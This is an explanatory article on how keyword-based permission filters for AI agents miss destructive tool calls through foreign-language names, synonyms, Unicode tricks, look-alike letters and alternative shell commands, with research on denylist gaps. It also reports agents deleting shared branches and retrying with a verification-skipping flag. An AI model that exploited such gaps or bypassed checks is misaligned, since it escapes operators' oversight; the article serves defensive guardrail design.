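# Language and naming gaps in keyword-based guardrails for AI agents

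## What a keyword guardrail checks and what it can miss

A keyword guardrail, or keyword filter, is a rule that allows or blocks an AI agent's action when the action's text matches a listed word, prefix or pattern. Developers write these rules to stop agents from deleting records, moving money or changing live systems without permission. The rules check the text of tool names, argument values and shell commands (lines of text that tell an operating system which program to run). But the same operation can be called `delete_customer` in one company's software and `eliminar_cliente` in another's, and a filter that blocks only the English name will let the Spanish one run. How often this happens depends on who named the operations, which language they used, and their habits of abbreviation and jargon.

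### Agents and tool calls

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. The model is a large language model (LLM), which by itself only produces text. The tools are functions that can act on the world, and the instructions specify how the model should behave. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run one of the functions. The program around the model runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

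OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent with one tool, `cancel_order`, which takes one argument, `orderId`. When a customer asks to cancel order 123, the model writes a call containing the tool name (`cancel_order`), the argument name (`orderId`) and the argument value (123). The developer chose both names in advance, so they are the same in every call, but the model fills in the value each time. When a tool is general-purpose, such as one that runs database queries or shell commands, its name reveals very little about what a call does, and almost all the important information is in the argument value.

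Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling external tools. An MCP server describes each tool by a name, a schema for its arguments and, optionally, a description and annotations, in which the developer declares the tool's effect. Tool names should have between 1 and 128 characters and use only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. These rules don't restrict which words a name contains, so a developer can give a tool that erases customer accounts any name that fits the length and character limits.

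### Three places for a filter

A filter can check the user's request before it reaches the model, the model's answer before it reaches the user, or a tool call before the program runs it. OpenAI calls these input, output and tool guardrails.

A guardrail that checks only the request and the answer misses the tool calls in between. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes how the model picks a tool and its parameters and the agent then runs the tool, with no validation between the two steps. A harmless-sounding request can also lead to a destructive call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, gives an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent listed the branches on the shared server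 and issued a command to delete them. A keyword filter on the request would have caught this only if "clean up" were on its list of dangerous phrases, and it would then have blocked many harmless requests to tidy code.

A keyword guardrail can miss more when agents work in a chain. In OpenAI's toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer, so OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

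### Kinds of rule

The permission systems in current agent products check tool calls using a few matching methods. Google's *Policy engine*, which documents the rules in the terminal agent Gemini CLI, covers nearly all of these methods.

| Kind of rule | When it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | The tool name equals the listed name | `write_file` |
| Prefix | The command begins with the listed text | `git` |
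| Wildcard | The name fits a pattern in which `*` stands for any text | `github_get_*` |
| Regular expression | The text fits a formal pattern of characters, repeats and alternatives | `order_[0-9]+` |
| Word list | Any listed word occurs anywhere in the text | delete, remove, drop |

In practice, a word list is often a regular expression or a set of wildcard patterns. It has its own line because, unlike exact names and prefixes, it can match text in the middle of a name.

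Products also differ in which text the rule checks. Google converts a tool's arguments into a single string and tests the regular expression against it. OpenAI's *Rules*, for the coding agent Codex, treats a command as a list of separate words and compares them one by one from the start. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, for an agent that manages Azure cloud systems, lets an administrator match argument text only for tools that execute commands. For every other tool, the rule can check only the name.

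### Allow, deny or ask

When a rule matches, the program runs the call, refuses it, or holds it until somebody approves. Docker's *Permissions* gives this configuration for an agent that works with GitHub, a site where developers store and share code:

```yaml
permissions:
  allow:
    - "github_get_*"
    - "github_list_*"
    - "github_search_*"
  deny:
    - "github_delete_*"
    - "github_close_*"
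```

The program checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then any ask rules. A call to `github_list_issues` runs at once. A call to `github_delete_file` fails, and the agent gets an error. A call to `github_create_issue` matches no rule, so what happens depends on the session's safety mode. In strict mode the program asks the user. In restricted mode, which Docker intends for unattended runs, it refuses any call that it hasn't classed as safe. In autonomous mode it runs the call, so a deletion tool that the deny rules miss can delete files without a prompt.

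Products also differ in how they handle a call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule. Docker and Microsoft run the call. Anthropic's Claude Code and Codex apply the stricter rule, so the user gets a prompt. Google lets the rule's author decide by setting a priority number. Products also differ when nobody is there to answer a prompt. Gemini CLI treats "ask" as a refusal, while Microsoft's agent in its autonomous mode treats it as approval. An auditor who reads the lists can't tell what the filter will do without also knowing which rule takes priority and what happens when nobody answers.

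The reviewer behind an ask rule can be a person or a model, and people do the job poorly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and, partway through, saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A semantic classifier, a model that judges what an action means, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own systems and had less to lose than real users, so the experiment may understate how careful real users are. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use, but this is weak evidence by itself because most prompts concern harmless commands. Still, an ask rule that relies on a tired person probably works more like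 an allow rule than its author intended.

### Misses, false blocks and coverage

A miss is an action that the rule's author meant to stop and that the rule lets through. A false block is a harmless action that the rule stops. Coverage measures how much of an operation's vocabulary the filter recognises. For an operation o with the set of names N(o), and a filter that matches the set of names L,

coverage = |N(o) ∩ L| / |N(o)|

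or, in words, the number of names for the operation that the filter matches, divided by the number of names the operation has.

Take a company with ten tools and a rule that blocks any tool name containing `delete`, `remove` or `drop`.

| Tool | Can it destroy data? | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_customer` | Yes | Blocks | Correct |
| `remove_invoice` | Yes | Blocks | Correct |
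| `eliminar_cliente` | Yes | Passes | Miss |
| `purge_archive` | Yes | Passes | Miss |
| `dlt_cust` | Yes | Passes | Miss |
| `tx_4471` | Yes | Passes | Miss |
| `run_query` | Yes, through its argument | Passes | Miss |
| `list_deleted_items` | No | Blocks | False block |
| `get_customer` | No | Passes | Correct |
| `get_invoice` | No | Passes | Correct |

The rule blocks two of the seven tools that can destroy data, so its coverage is 29%. It also wrongly blocks `list_deleted_items`, a harmless report whose name contains `delete`, so two of its three blocks (67%) are correct.

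The misses have different causes. `eliminar_cliente` is Spanish for "delete customer", `purge_archive` uses an English synonym, `dlt_cust` is an abbreviation, and `tx_4471` is a transaction code that outsiders wouldn't recognize. `run_query` is accurately named, but whether it reads a table or erases one depends on the query in its argument. Adding `purge` and `eliminar` to the list would raise coverage to 4/7 (57%) with no new false blocks among these ten tools. Someone who knows what `dlt_cust` and `tx_4471` do would have to add an entry for each. Blocking `run_query` would also stop every harmless query.

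If a human reviewer checked the five misses and stopped them at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop fewer than one on average. They might do even worse here, because the command in that experiment was plainly dangerous, and nobody could guess the danger from `tx_4471`.

Coverage counts each name once, however often agents use it. If 90 of every 100 destructive calls in this company go to `delete_customer` and `remove_invoice`, the rule stops 90% of them even though it covers only 29% of the names. In an office whose tools all have Spanish names, the same rule might stop none. A single figure for a filter is therefore ambiguous unless readers know whether it is a share of names or of calls.

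An allowlist reverses the errors of a denylist. A new or oddly named tool matches no entry, so the guardrail wrongly blocks it or prompts for approval. Misses happen when permissions are too broad. For example, the pattern `get_*` allows any tool whose name starts with `get_`, whatever the tool does.

### Accidental and deliberate misses

Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and do more than the user authorised. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice.

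An overeager or mistaken agent calls the tool that fits the task, under whatever name the developer gave it, without trying to get past the filter. The filter misses the call only if nobody listed that name. An attacker deliberately looks for unlisted names. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, also distinguishes between these cases and worries more about the attacker.

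When dangerous calls are accidental, the share that gets through equals the share that uses unlisted names. Preventing accidents therefore depends on improving average coverage, weighted by use, and each common name on the list prevents some accidents. Average coverage hardly matters against someone searching for a gap. A longer list makes the search longer, but one reachable gap is enough, whether coverage is 29% or 99%.

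Software security calls this weakness an "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", listed as *CWE-184* in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. According to MITRE, such lists often contain only the best-known bad inputs, and minor variations may succeed where the common attack fails. MITRE advises developers to use a denylist only for spotting suspicious activity and to add mechanisms that admit known good input. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, found the same weakness in agents, where between 69.0% and 98.6% of real command denylists could not fully block the operations they targeted.

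The vendors acknowledge these limits. Docker says its permissions help prevent accidental operations and tells users not to rely on them as a security boundary for untrusted agents. Anthropic does not consider a deny or ask rule on a shell command a security boundary, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does not consider its allowlist a security control.

Retries make it harder to separate accidental misses from deliberate ones. In another case from Anthropic's log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent, with no attacker involved, tried again with a flag that skips verification. An agent that gets an error from `delete_customer` and looks for another way to finish the job will tend to use names outside the list, because the listed ones are blocked. Accidental misses may therefore be more frequent than ordinary usage would suggest. Google and OpenAI both let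 whoever writes a rule attach an explanation to the refusal, and OpenAI suggests naming an alternative there, which at least gives the agent a legitimate option.

### Why teams still use them

Speed is the most obvious reason to use a keyword guardrail. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed safeguards for simulated robots. A system that only matches strings and states added 0.00 seconds per episode, to two decimal places. Guard models, which are classifiers trained to label requests or actions as safe or unsafe, added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and systems that hand key steps to a general LLM added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds.

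Fixed-rule checks also take less time and computation than LLM checks. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a fixed-rule gate for tool calls that decides in microseconds and never calls a model. They also reimplemented a rival design in which an LLM checks every call that changes data. Those checks lengthened runs by 74% and required 347 model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations.

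A fixed rule also always produces the same result for the same call, and people can read it. In Codex, the author of a rule can record the reason for it and list commands that should and should not match. Codex tests those examples when it loads the file, and a separate command shows which rules apply to a given call. Claude Code users can keep their rules in version control, where colleagues can review each change. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule to allow shell commands.

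A predictable rule can still be wrong. Yu and colleagues had an LLM turn written policies into rules, and one rule required authentication before any action, which blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication. Another would have required a customer's approval just to check a flight's status. The gate would have enforced both rules as written, but the researchers could find such defects without running a model, by comparing each rule with the tool definitions. With the repaired rules in place, the share of data-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Those rules covered a small, known set of tools and took account of arguments and earlier results, so the drop supports using fixed rules on a closed set of tools but provides little evidence about how well word lists work on unfamiliar names.

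Many teams combine the two approaches, and AWS recommends mixing fast fixed checks with AI-based ones to keep delays short. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measures one such system, which uses quick checks on where a call's data came from for most decisions and sends the remaining 3.1% to an LLM judge, a general model that assesses the action. The average delay per run is 0.073 seconds, compared with 2.40 seconds when the judge reviews every call. The quick checks have to be right about the other 96.9%, because a harmful call that they pass never reaches the judge.

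## How a filter reads a name: spelling, scripts and word boundaries

A computer stores a name as a series of numbers, and a keyword filter compares those numbers with those of the words on its list. Two names that look the same on screen can consist of different numbers, and one word can have several accepted spellings. Normalisation reduces these differences by rewriting text into one standard form before the filter matches it. The table shows how a filter that blocks any name containing the word `löschen` processes `KundenLöschen`, German for "delete customers".

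| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Innocent case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Bytes | `KundenLöschen` | An escape code in place of ö |
| Unicode normalisation | `KundenLöschen`, with ö in either of two stored forms | `KundenLöschen`, with ö in one stored form | `loeschen`, the same word without the umlaut |
| Splitting | `KundenLöschen` | `Kunden`, `Löschen` | `删除客户`, Chinese for "delete customer" |
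| Case folding | `Kunden`, `Löschen` | `kunden`, `löschen` | `KALDIR`, Turkish for "remove" in capitals |
| Stemming | `kunden`, `löschen` | `kund`, `lösch` | `dlt`, short for "delete" |
| Matching | `kund`, `lösch` and the stemmed list | Block | `dropdown`, which contains `drop` |

A filter has to split a name into words before folding case, because folding erases the capitals that splitting relies on. If it folds first, it gets `kundenlöschen` and can't find the boundary between the two words. A simple wildcard such as `*delete*` skips most of these steps, so its author has to list the variants by hand.

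### Characters and accents

Decoding turns bytes into characters. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, covers the world's writing systems. *Source Code Handling* (Davis, 2023) put its size at over 149,000 letters and symbols. The first 128 characters, called ASCII, include unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation.

A filter can miss a word if it reads the text before the program decodes it. W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, describes a search for "suçon" in a file that spells the ç as a numeric escape code. A plain text editor doesn't find the word, but a browser that expands the code first does. Agents often send tool calls as JSON, a text format for structured data that allows similar codes. Python's standard JSON writer replaces every non-ASCII character with a code unless the developer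 turns this off. A rule that searches this raw JSON for `löschen` will never match. The rule for `delete` still works, so a team that tests only English words won't notice the problem. The filter should check the values after the program has parsed them.

Even after decoding, ö can be either a single character or an ordinary o followed by a separate mark that puts two dots over it. Keyboards and operating systems produce both versions, which look the same. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines a form called NFC that makes them identical. Converting text to NFC splits every accented letter into a base letter and its marks, puts the marks in a fixed order and recombines them into single characters where these exist.

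A broader form, NFKC, also removes many differences of style. It turns the joined letters ﬁ into f and i, and a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5. The consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because some of those differences affect meaning. In W3C's example, 8½ becomes 81/2, which would be a serious error in a rule that limits payments. A filter can avoid most of the damage by normalising a copy for word matching and leaving the original call unchanged.

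Neither form changes ASCII text. Tool names that follow MCP's recommendation contain only ASCII characters, so Unicode normalisation does nothing for them. It helps with argument values, file names and database tables, where people write in their own language.

Under the same recommendation, a German developer who wants to name a tool `löschen` has to respell it, usually as `loeschen` and sometimes as `loschen`. No Unicode normalization form makes these spellings match, because they contain different letters. Stripping accents from `löschen` gives `loschen` but not `loeschen`, and a rule that turned every `oe` into `ö` would rewrite the English word `does` as `dös`. Listing all three spellings in the filter is simpler and safer.

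### Splitting a name into words

People read `delete_customer` and `deleteCustomer` as two words each, but a program needs rules to find the boundary. In its guidance on programming languages, the Unicode Consortium places boundaries on either side of an underscore or hyphen, between a lower-case letter and a capital, and before a capital followed by a lower-case letter. The last rule keeps acronyms whole, so `snakeELEPHANTSnake` splits into `snake`, `ELEPHANT` and `Snake`. The consortium wrote these rules to help detect look-alike letters, but a keyword filter needs the same boundaries.

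The rules don't split names at digits. If a developer names the second version of a tool `delete2`, a filter that compares whole words finds no match for `delete`.

Capitals help a filter split a name into words only in scripts that have them. W3C notes that most scripts don't, including Arabic, the scripts of India and those used for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Chinese and Japanese also don't put spaces between words. The name `删除客户` ("delete customer") has no underscore, space or capital to split at, so an exact comparison with the list entry `删除` ("delete") fails. The filter has to search inside the name or use software that divides Chinese text into words with a dictionary or a trained model, and such software sometimes divides it in the wrong place.

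### Capitals and the Turkish i

Case folding makes `Delete`, `DELETE` and `delete` identical. Unicode's default folding turns I into i, which is right for English but wrong for Turkish, where I is the capital of dotless ı and the capital of i is İ. UnicodeFYI's *Case Folding* gives the example of the Turkish word "kısa" ("short"), whose capital form KISA folds to "kisa" and so doesn't match "kısa". A filter that lists `kaldır` ("remove") likewise misses `KALDIR`, which folds to `kaldir`.

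Turkish case-folding rules fix this but break English names, because they turn `WIPE` into `wıpe`. A company with Turkish staff may well use both languages in one system, so the filter should fold each name both ways and look up both results. It should also normalise again before comparing, because folding can leave text that is no longer normalised.

### Stems and partial matches

A stemmer strips grammatical endings so that one list entry covers several forms of a word. The widely used Porter stemmer for English reduces "delete", "deletes", "deleted", "deleting" and "deletion" to `delet`. It also reduces "terminate" and "terminal" to `termin`, so a filter that uses it to block `terminate` would also block a harmless tool called `open_terminal`. Stemming can also bring back errors that splitting names into words had removed. A filter that compares whole words allows `list_deleted_items`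 because "deleted" isn't "delete", but stemming makes the two match, so the filter wrongly blocks the report again.

A stemmer removes word endings, so it doesn't help with abbreviations like `dlt`, which is missing letters from the middle and still needs its own entry.

The last choice is whether a listed word must match a whole word in the name or may appear anywhere in it. Searching anywhere finds `删除客户`, `delete2` and names that run words together, such as `deletecustomer`, but it also blocks `open_dropdown`, which contains `drop`. Whole-word matching allows `open_dropdown` but misses the other three. Most regular expression dialects also count the underscore as part of a word, so a whole-word pattern for `delete` doesn't match `delete_customer`. An author who adds word boundaries to prevent false blocks can therefore disable the rule for nearly every tool it was meant to stop. Splitting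 the name into words before matching avoids this problem.

### Look-alike letters

The Latin a and the Cyrillic а look the same in most fonts but are different characters, and neither NFC nor NFKC merges them. Davis gives the example of a fake "paypal.com" whose first a is Cyrillic. The Unicode Consortium has worked on countering this kind of deception since 2004.

Its main defence is in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as UTS #39. The standard includes a table that maps each character to a prototype, which stands for all the characters that look like it. A program uses the table to compute a "skeleton" of a name:

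1. Take accented letters apart.
2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Take accented letters apart again.

For right-to-left text, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen. Two names are confusable if their skeletons are equal. The English word "scope" and the five Cyrillic letters that look like it both have the skeleton `scope`.

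A filter that compares skeletons has to compute them for the words on its list as well as for the names it checks. The table maps m to rn, which looks similar in small type, so the skeleton of `remove` is `rernove`. If the list held only plain words, the filter would miss even an ordinary `remove`. The filter also has to recompute the list's skeletons whenever the consortium updates the table. NFC is more stable, because any two versions of Unicode give the same result for characters they both contain.

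The look-alike table, which has about 6,565 entries, can also conflict with NFKC. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo lists the characters on which they differ. For example, the table maps the old long s (ſ) to the similar-looking f, but NFKC turns it into an s. A filter that uses both can therefore get different results depending on which it applies first.

Skeletons suit denylists better than allowlists. Treating similar-looking names as equal makes a denylist block more calls, including some it should allow. It also makes an allowlist permit more calls, so a tool would run just because its name looked like an approved one. An allowlist should require the exact characters.

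### Why strict script rules reject real names

UTS #39 also describes a simpler test for names that mix scripts. Each character has a set of scripts that people use it in, while digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script. The program looks for a script that all the characters share. "Circle" with three Cyrillic letters among the Latin ones has no shared script, so it counts as mixed. The all-Cyrillic imitation of "scope" passes because its letters share a script, so only the skeleton comparison catches it.

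The standard offers several levels of strictness. Each level in the table accepts everything that the levels above it accept.

| Level | What it accepts | A legitimate name it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII only | Unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation | `löschen` |
| Single script | Characters that share a script | `HTTPリクエスト` (Japanese, "HTTP request") |
| Highly restrictive | Also Latin mixed with Chinese, Japanese or Korean | `HTTPसर्वर` (Hindi, "HTTP server") |
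| Moderately restrictive | Also Latin mixed with one other common script, except Greek and Cyrillic | `HTTPЗапрос` (Russian, "HTTP request") |
| Minimally restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | None for mixing scripts |

Programmers outside the English-speaking world routinely mix scripts in identifiers, because technical terms such as HTTP stay in Latin letters. Rules against mixing scripts cause the most trouble for Russian and Greek developers, since their alphabets share the most letter shapes with Latin. The Unicode Consortium therefore advises against applying the mixed-script test directly to whole identifiers.

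Its alternative is to split the identifier first and test each piece. `HTTPЗапрос` becomes `HTTP` and `Запрос`, each in one script. The Hindi name doesn't split, because its script has no capitals, but it still passes. A mixed-script piece counts as confusing only if the same shapes could also spell a name in a single script, and Hindi letters don't look like Latin ones. The test does flag the Russian word `Строка` ("string") when its last letter is a Latin a.

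Invisible characters cause a similar problem. The Persian word for "update" contains a zero-width non-joiner, an invisible character that keeps two letters from connecting. Without it, the letters spell the man's name Behrooz. A filter that rejects all invisible characters would reject correctly spelled Persian. A filter that deletes them from names but not from its keyword list would miss "update", which someone writing a read-only rule might well want to catch.

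Warnings about individual characters don't work well either. The consortium finds that highlighting every letter that resembles an ASCII one gives too many false alarms in non-Latin scripts. People who write in those scripts turn the warnings off, although they are the most likely to mix up similar letters by accident. A keyword filter can check only whether a name has the same skeleton as a listed word without being that word. Few ordinary names in any language will meet that narrower condition.

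### Deliberately altered names

Normalisation also undoes some deliberate changes that leave a word readable to a person. NFKC recovers words written in decorative letters, deleting invisible characters recovers words broken up by them, and skeletons recover words spelled with look-alike characters.

None of these methods restores missing letters or corrects a misspelling. Approximate matching, which accepts words that differ from a listed one by a letter or so, can find some misspellings, but it would also block `crop_image` because "crop" is one letter away from "drop". No method can find a listed word that isn't in the text, for example because the program assembles it only when it runs.

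Developers fix tool names in advance, so a team can check them when it connects a tool, before any agent calls it. UTS #39 suggests a "soft no" for suspicious names at registration, which the applicant can appeal. A person can then review a strange name once, without an agent waiting for an answer. Argument values and shell commands are new in every call, so a team can't check them in advance.

A filter may also read a command differently from the program that runs it. In the programming language Ada, `so3` and `SO3` are the same name, but a case-sensitive filter treats them as two. Shells are much more complicated because they rewrite a command line in several ways before running it, so a filter that checks the original text has to predict the result. Each rewriting step that the filter leaves out or gets slightly wrong is a gap, however complete the word list. The ParseGap study measures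 such disagreements between checkers and shells.

In 2025 Cursor removed the denylist from its code editor but kept the allowlist. Cursor's *Agent Security* now calls the allowlist and other settings that let commands run without an approval prompt "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

### The record of enterprise detection rules

Security teams faced the same problem before AI agents existed. Large organisations collect logs from their computers in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which raises an alert when an event matches a rule. Many rules look for words in command lines. In *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023), presented at USENIX Security 2024, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could avoid these rules.

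Researchers took 292 rules for newly started Windows programs from Sigma, a widely used public collection. For each rule, they tried to reproduce the malicious action and confirm that the rule caught it. Then they looked for another command line that did the same thing without triggering that rule or any other. They could fully evade 110 rules and partly evade another 19, or 44% in total. They suspected that 51 more could be evaded but could not confirm it, so 44% is a minimum. Another 12 rules failed to detect what they were written to detect.

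The changes were small, such as reordering arguments. Uetz and colleagues also point out that someone can evade a rule by accident, by writing a command in a way the rule's writer didn't expect. The 44% is a share of rules, so it doesn't measure what share of real attacks got past them.

An agent's command filter probably has a harder task than SIEM rules do. SIEM rules are applied to a command when the operating system starts the program. By then, most disguises must be gone or the program wouldn't run. When a filter checks an agent's command before the shell reads it, those disguises can still be in place.

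Uetz and colleagues didn't think better rules could solve the problem, because nobody can list every variation. They built AMIDES, a system that runs alongside the rules and learns from them. It removes certain punctuation from each command line, splits the rest into terms and gives rare terms more weight. A classifier then decides whether the command looks more like the search terms in the rules or more like the organisation's normal activity. They trained it on two weeks of logs from an organisation with more than 50,000 users, then tested it on the next two weeks of logs and 512 evasions they had written by hand.

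AMIDES detected 358 of the 512 evasions (70%) and raised no false alerts on 74.4 million harmless events. At a more sensitive setting, it detected 75%, but only about one alert in ten was genuine. For each evasion it detected, it also ranked the rules the attacker had probably evaded, and the correct rule was in the top ten 95% of the time. It processed about 13,000 events per second on one processor core, fast enough to check every command an agent issues.

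The absence of false alerts is limited evidence, because the logs came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related applications, with only 266 different program names in four weeks. A coding agent's commands vary far more, so a classifier of this kind would probably raise more false alarms on them. AMIDES also depends on similarity to known rules, so it can recognise an altered version of a listed command. But `eliminar_cliente` shares no terms with a rule about `delete`, so the method would have little basis for matching the two.

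Later work shows how hard it is to keep such rules in balance. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced 6,859 rules from Sigma and a collection by the software company Splunk. In 56% of cases, rule writers had changed what the rule detects at least once. Between a quarter and a third of the rules alternated between revisions that caught more activity and revisions that raised fewer false alerts, without settling. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions added to silence false alerts build up and tend to stay. Keyword filters for agents face the same pressure, since every false block gives somebody a reason to add an exception and few people will come back to remove it.

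*Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) describes a system that takes an existing rule, identifies substitute techniques an attacker could use on the organisation's own systems, and uses LLMs to help write extra rules for them. Uetz and colleagues had objected that generated rules aren't tuned to local activity and so may raise too many false alerts. Limiting the variants to systems the organisation runs partly answers that objection, but harmless activity on those systems can still match the new rules.

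Generated variants are also useful for testing. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) runs detection rules against versions of an attack produced by 11 kinds of automatic alteration, and records which versions the rules miss. A team can test a keyword filter in a similar way, using variants that people might write without trying to evade it. The team can write each listed word with and without accents, in capitals, in transliteration and joined to other words, then count how many of these variants the filter recognises.

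## Synonyms: many commands for one operation

Spelling rules help a filter recognise altered forms of a listed word, but not a different command that does the same job. A Linux system comes with hundreds of small programs, and many of them can print, overwrite or delete a file, though that is often not their main purpose. Anyone who writes a denylist has to think of all of them. Chen and Lin measured how often denylist writers miss some, using lists that developers had published with their projects.

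Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, such as `python`, `npm run` and `bash`. A user's own allow rules can't approve these commands, so an LLM judge reviews them instead. Researchers worked out by experiment that the list had 19 entries. They found a standard Linux utility that could also run arbitrary code but wasn't on the list, and reported the gap to the vendor. They also examined an open-source project whose developers had stopped six common commands, including `cat` and `head`, from printing `.env` files, which often hold passwords and keys. Other ordinary commands could still print the same files.

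### When an operation is only partly blocked

Chen and Lin define an operation by its effect, as a change from one state of the system to another. Two commands perform the same operation if they leave the same result, even if they work differently inside. A denylist *fully blocks* an operation if it stops every command that can perform it, with any arguments. It *incompletely blocks* the operation if it stops at least one such command and lets at least one other through. In terms of coverage, this means roughly

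0 < coverage < 1

If a list stops none of the commands, the researchers assume its author didn't care about the operation and leave it out of the count. For each operation they then calculate

incompletely blocked rate = lists that block it incompletely / lists that block it at all

This measure treats a list that stops 1 command out of 200 the same as a list that stops 199. That makes sense for the assumed threat, an attacker who has read the list, can choose which command the agent proposes, and needs only one gap.

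The study covers seven file operations: reading a file (printing its contents), writing given text to it, creating it, deleting it, copying it, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group. Moving a file counts as copying it and then deleting the original. The study excludes running code, which has no single visible effect on files, and network activity, which would have required simulated servers.

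The researchers infer what each list was meant to block from the list itself, without asking its writer. If a list blocks at least one way of performing an operation, they count that operation as a target. They argue that list writers forget individual commands but rarely leave an operation they care about completely unblocked, and that writers keep lists short because broad ones get in the way of normal work.

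This reasoning fits the `.env` list, where all six rules cover commands that print the same files, but it fits general-purpose commands less well. If an author blocks `python` to stop the agent from running arbitrary scripts, the rule counts as an attempt to block several file operations, because Python can perform them all. The list then fails on each one because other programs can perform them too. Such lists probably raise the reported rates, but the paper doesn't estimate by how much.

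### How the researchers found the alternatives

Their program, ShellSieve, puts the commands on a denylist and the commands installed on a test machine through the same three stages.

1. **Propose.** An LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a command's help text and manual, plus any entry in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers misuse. It suggests which of the seven operations the command can perform, and with which arguments. The command has to do this alone, without being combined with others.
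2. **Run.** ShellSieve tries each suggestion in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and checks the result. To test reading, it puts a random token in a file and looks for that token in the output. To test deletion, it creates a file and checks whether the file is gone afterwards. It ignores warnings and error codes, because a command that prints a secret along with a warning has still printed the secret.
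3. **Repair.** When a check fails, the LLM receives the error message and can revise its suggestion, for up to five rounds.

ShellSieve then compares the two sets of results. An installed command is a missed alternative if the denylist allows it and it performs an operation that the list blocks in another form. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees. Either a team or an attacker could easily afford to run a similar check on the team's list.

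ShellSieve runs every command, so the missed alternatives it reports are very likely real. It probably overlooks others, because the LLM may not identify everything a command can do and the rule against combining commands excludes many more. The researchers therefore call their figures a lower bound. That holds for the number of missed commands, but the rates could be too high if the inferred aims are wrong.

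All the tests used one system, Debian 13.5 with its standard programs. A developer's machine with databases, compilers and cloud tools installed has more commands and probably more alternatives, while a stripped-down container has fewer. The results don't cover macOS or Windows, which have different sets of commands.

### Most lists leave gaps

The researchers found 24,453 GitHub repositories with a denylist for Claude Code, 1,253 with one for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 142 with one for Codex. They randomly sampled 1,000 of the Claude Code repositories, and their final sample across the agents had 1,709 lists and 13,332 rules (one passage of the paper says 1,731 lists). Claude Code accounts for 95% of the repositories they found but only 59% of the final sample.

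Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that targeted an operation left it partly open, depending on the operation. More lists targeted deletion than any other operation. The overall pattern held across agents, with the rate above 46% for every operation in all three products.

The rate also stayed above 44% in every popularity group, measured by GitHub stars. The most popular projects, with at least 1,000 stars, had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations. But that group has only 11 lists, so a single list shifts its rate by at least nine percentage points, and the difference could be due to chance. Projects with fewer than 100 stars supplied 95% of the lists. Many of these are presumably personal projects, so the study is better evidence about individual developers' lists than about those that company security teams maintain.

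### What it would take to complete a list

Chen and Lin also counted the commands that an author would have to add to close each operation.

| Operation | Fewest additions | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Change owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |

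The average list in the sample has about eight rules, so covering every command for reading would make it many times longer. Covering every command for all the operations a list already targets would take 180 more rules on average and up to 603. This average is lower than the number for reading alone because many lists don't target reading.

The table also allows a rough estimate of coverage. A list that lacks 222 reading commands still blocks at least one, so at least 223 commands on the test machine can read a file. If the true total is close to 223, the most complete of these lists covers only about 10% of them. The same method gives a coverage of about 36% for deletion.

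Many of these commands have harmless uses that the new rules would also block, which is a bigger problem than typing in 217 entries. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counts the commands in 15,389 runs by an agent that could act only through a shell. The agent used `cat` 88,208 times, 43,330 of them (49.1%) to read files and the rest to write them. A rule that blocked `cat` by name to prevent overwriting would also have stopped those reads. Python accounted for 21.2% of the commands that changed something, and a command that starts a script usually includes the script's name but not what the script does.

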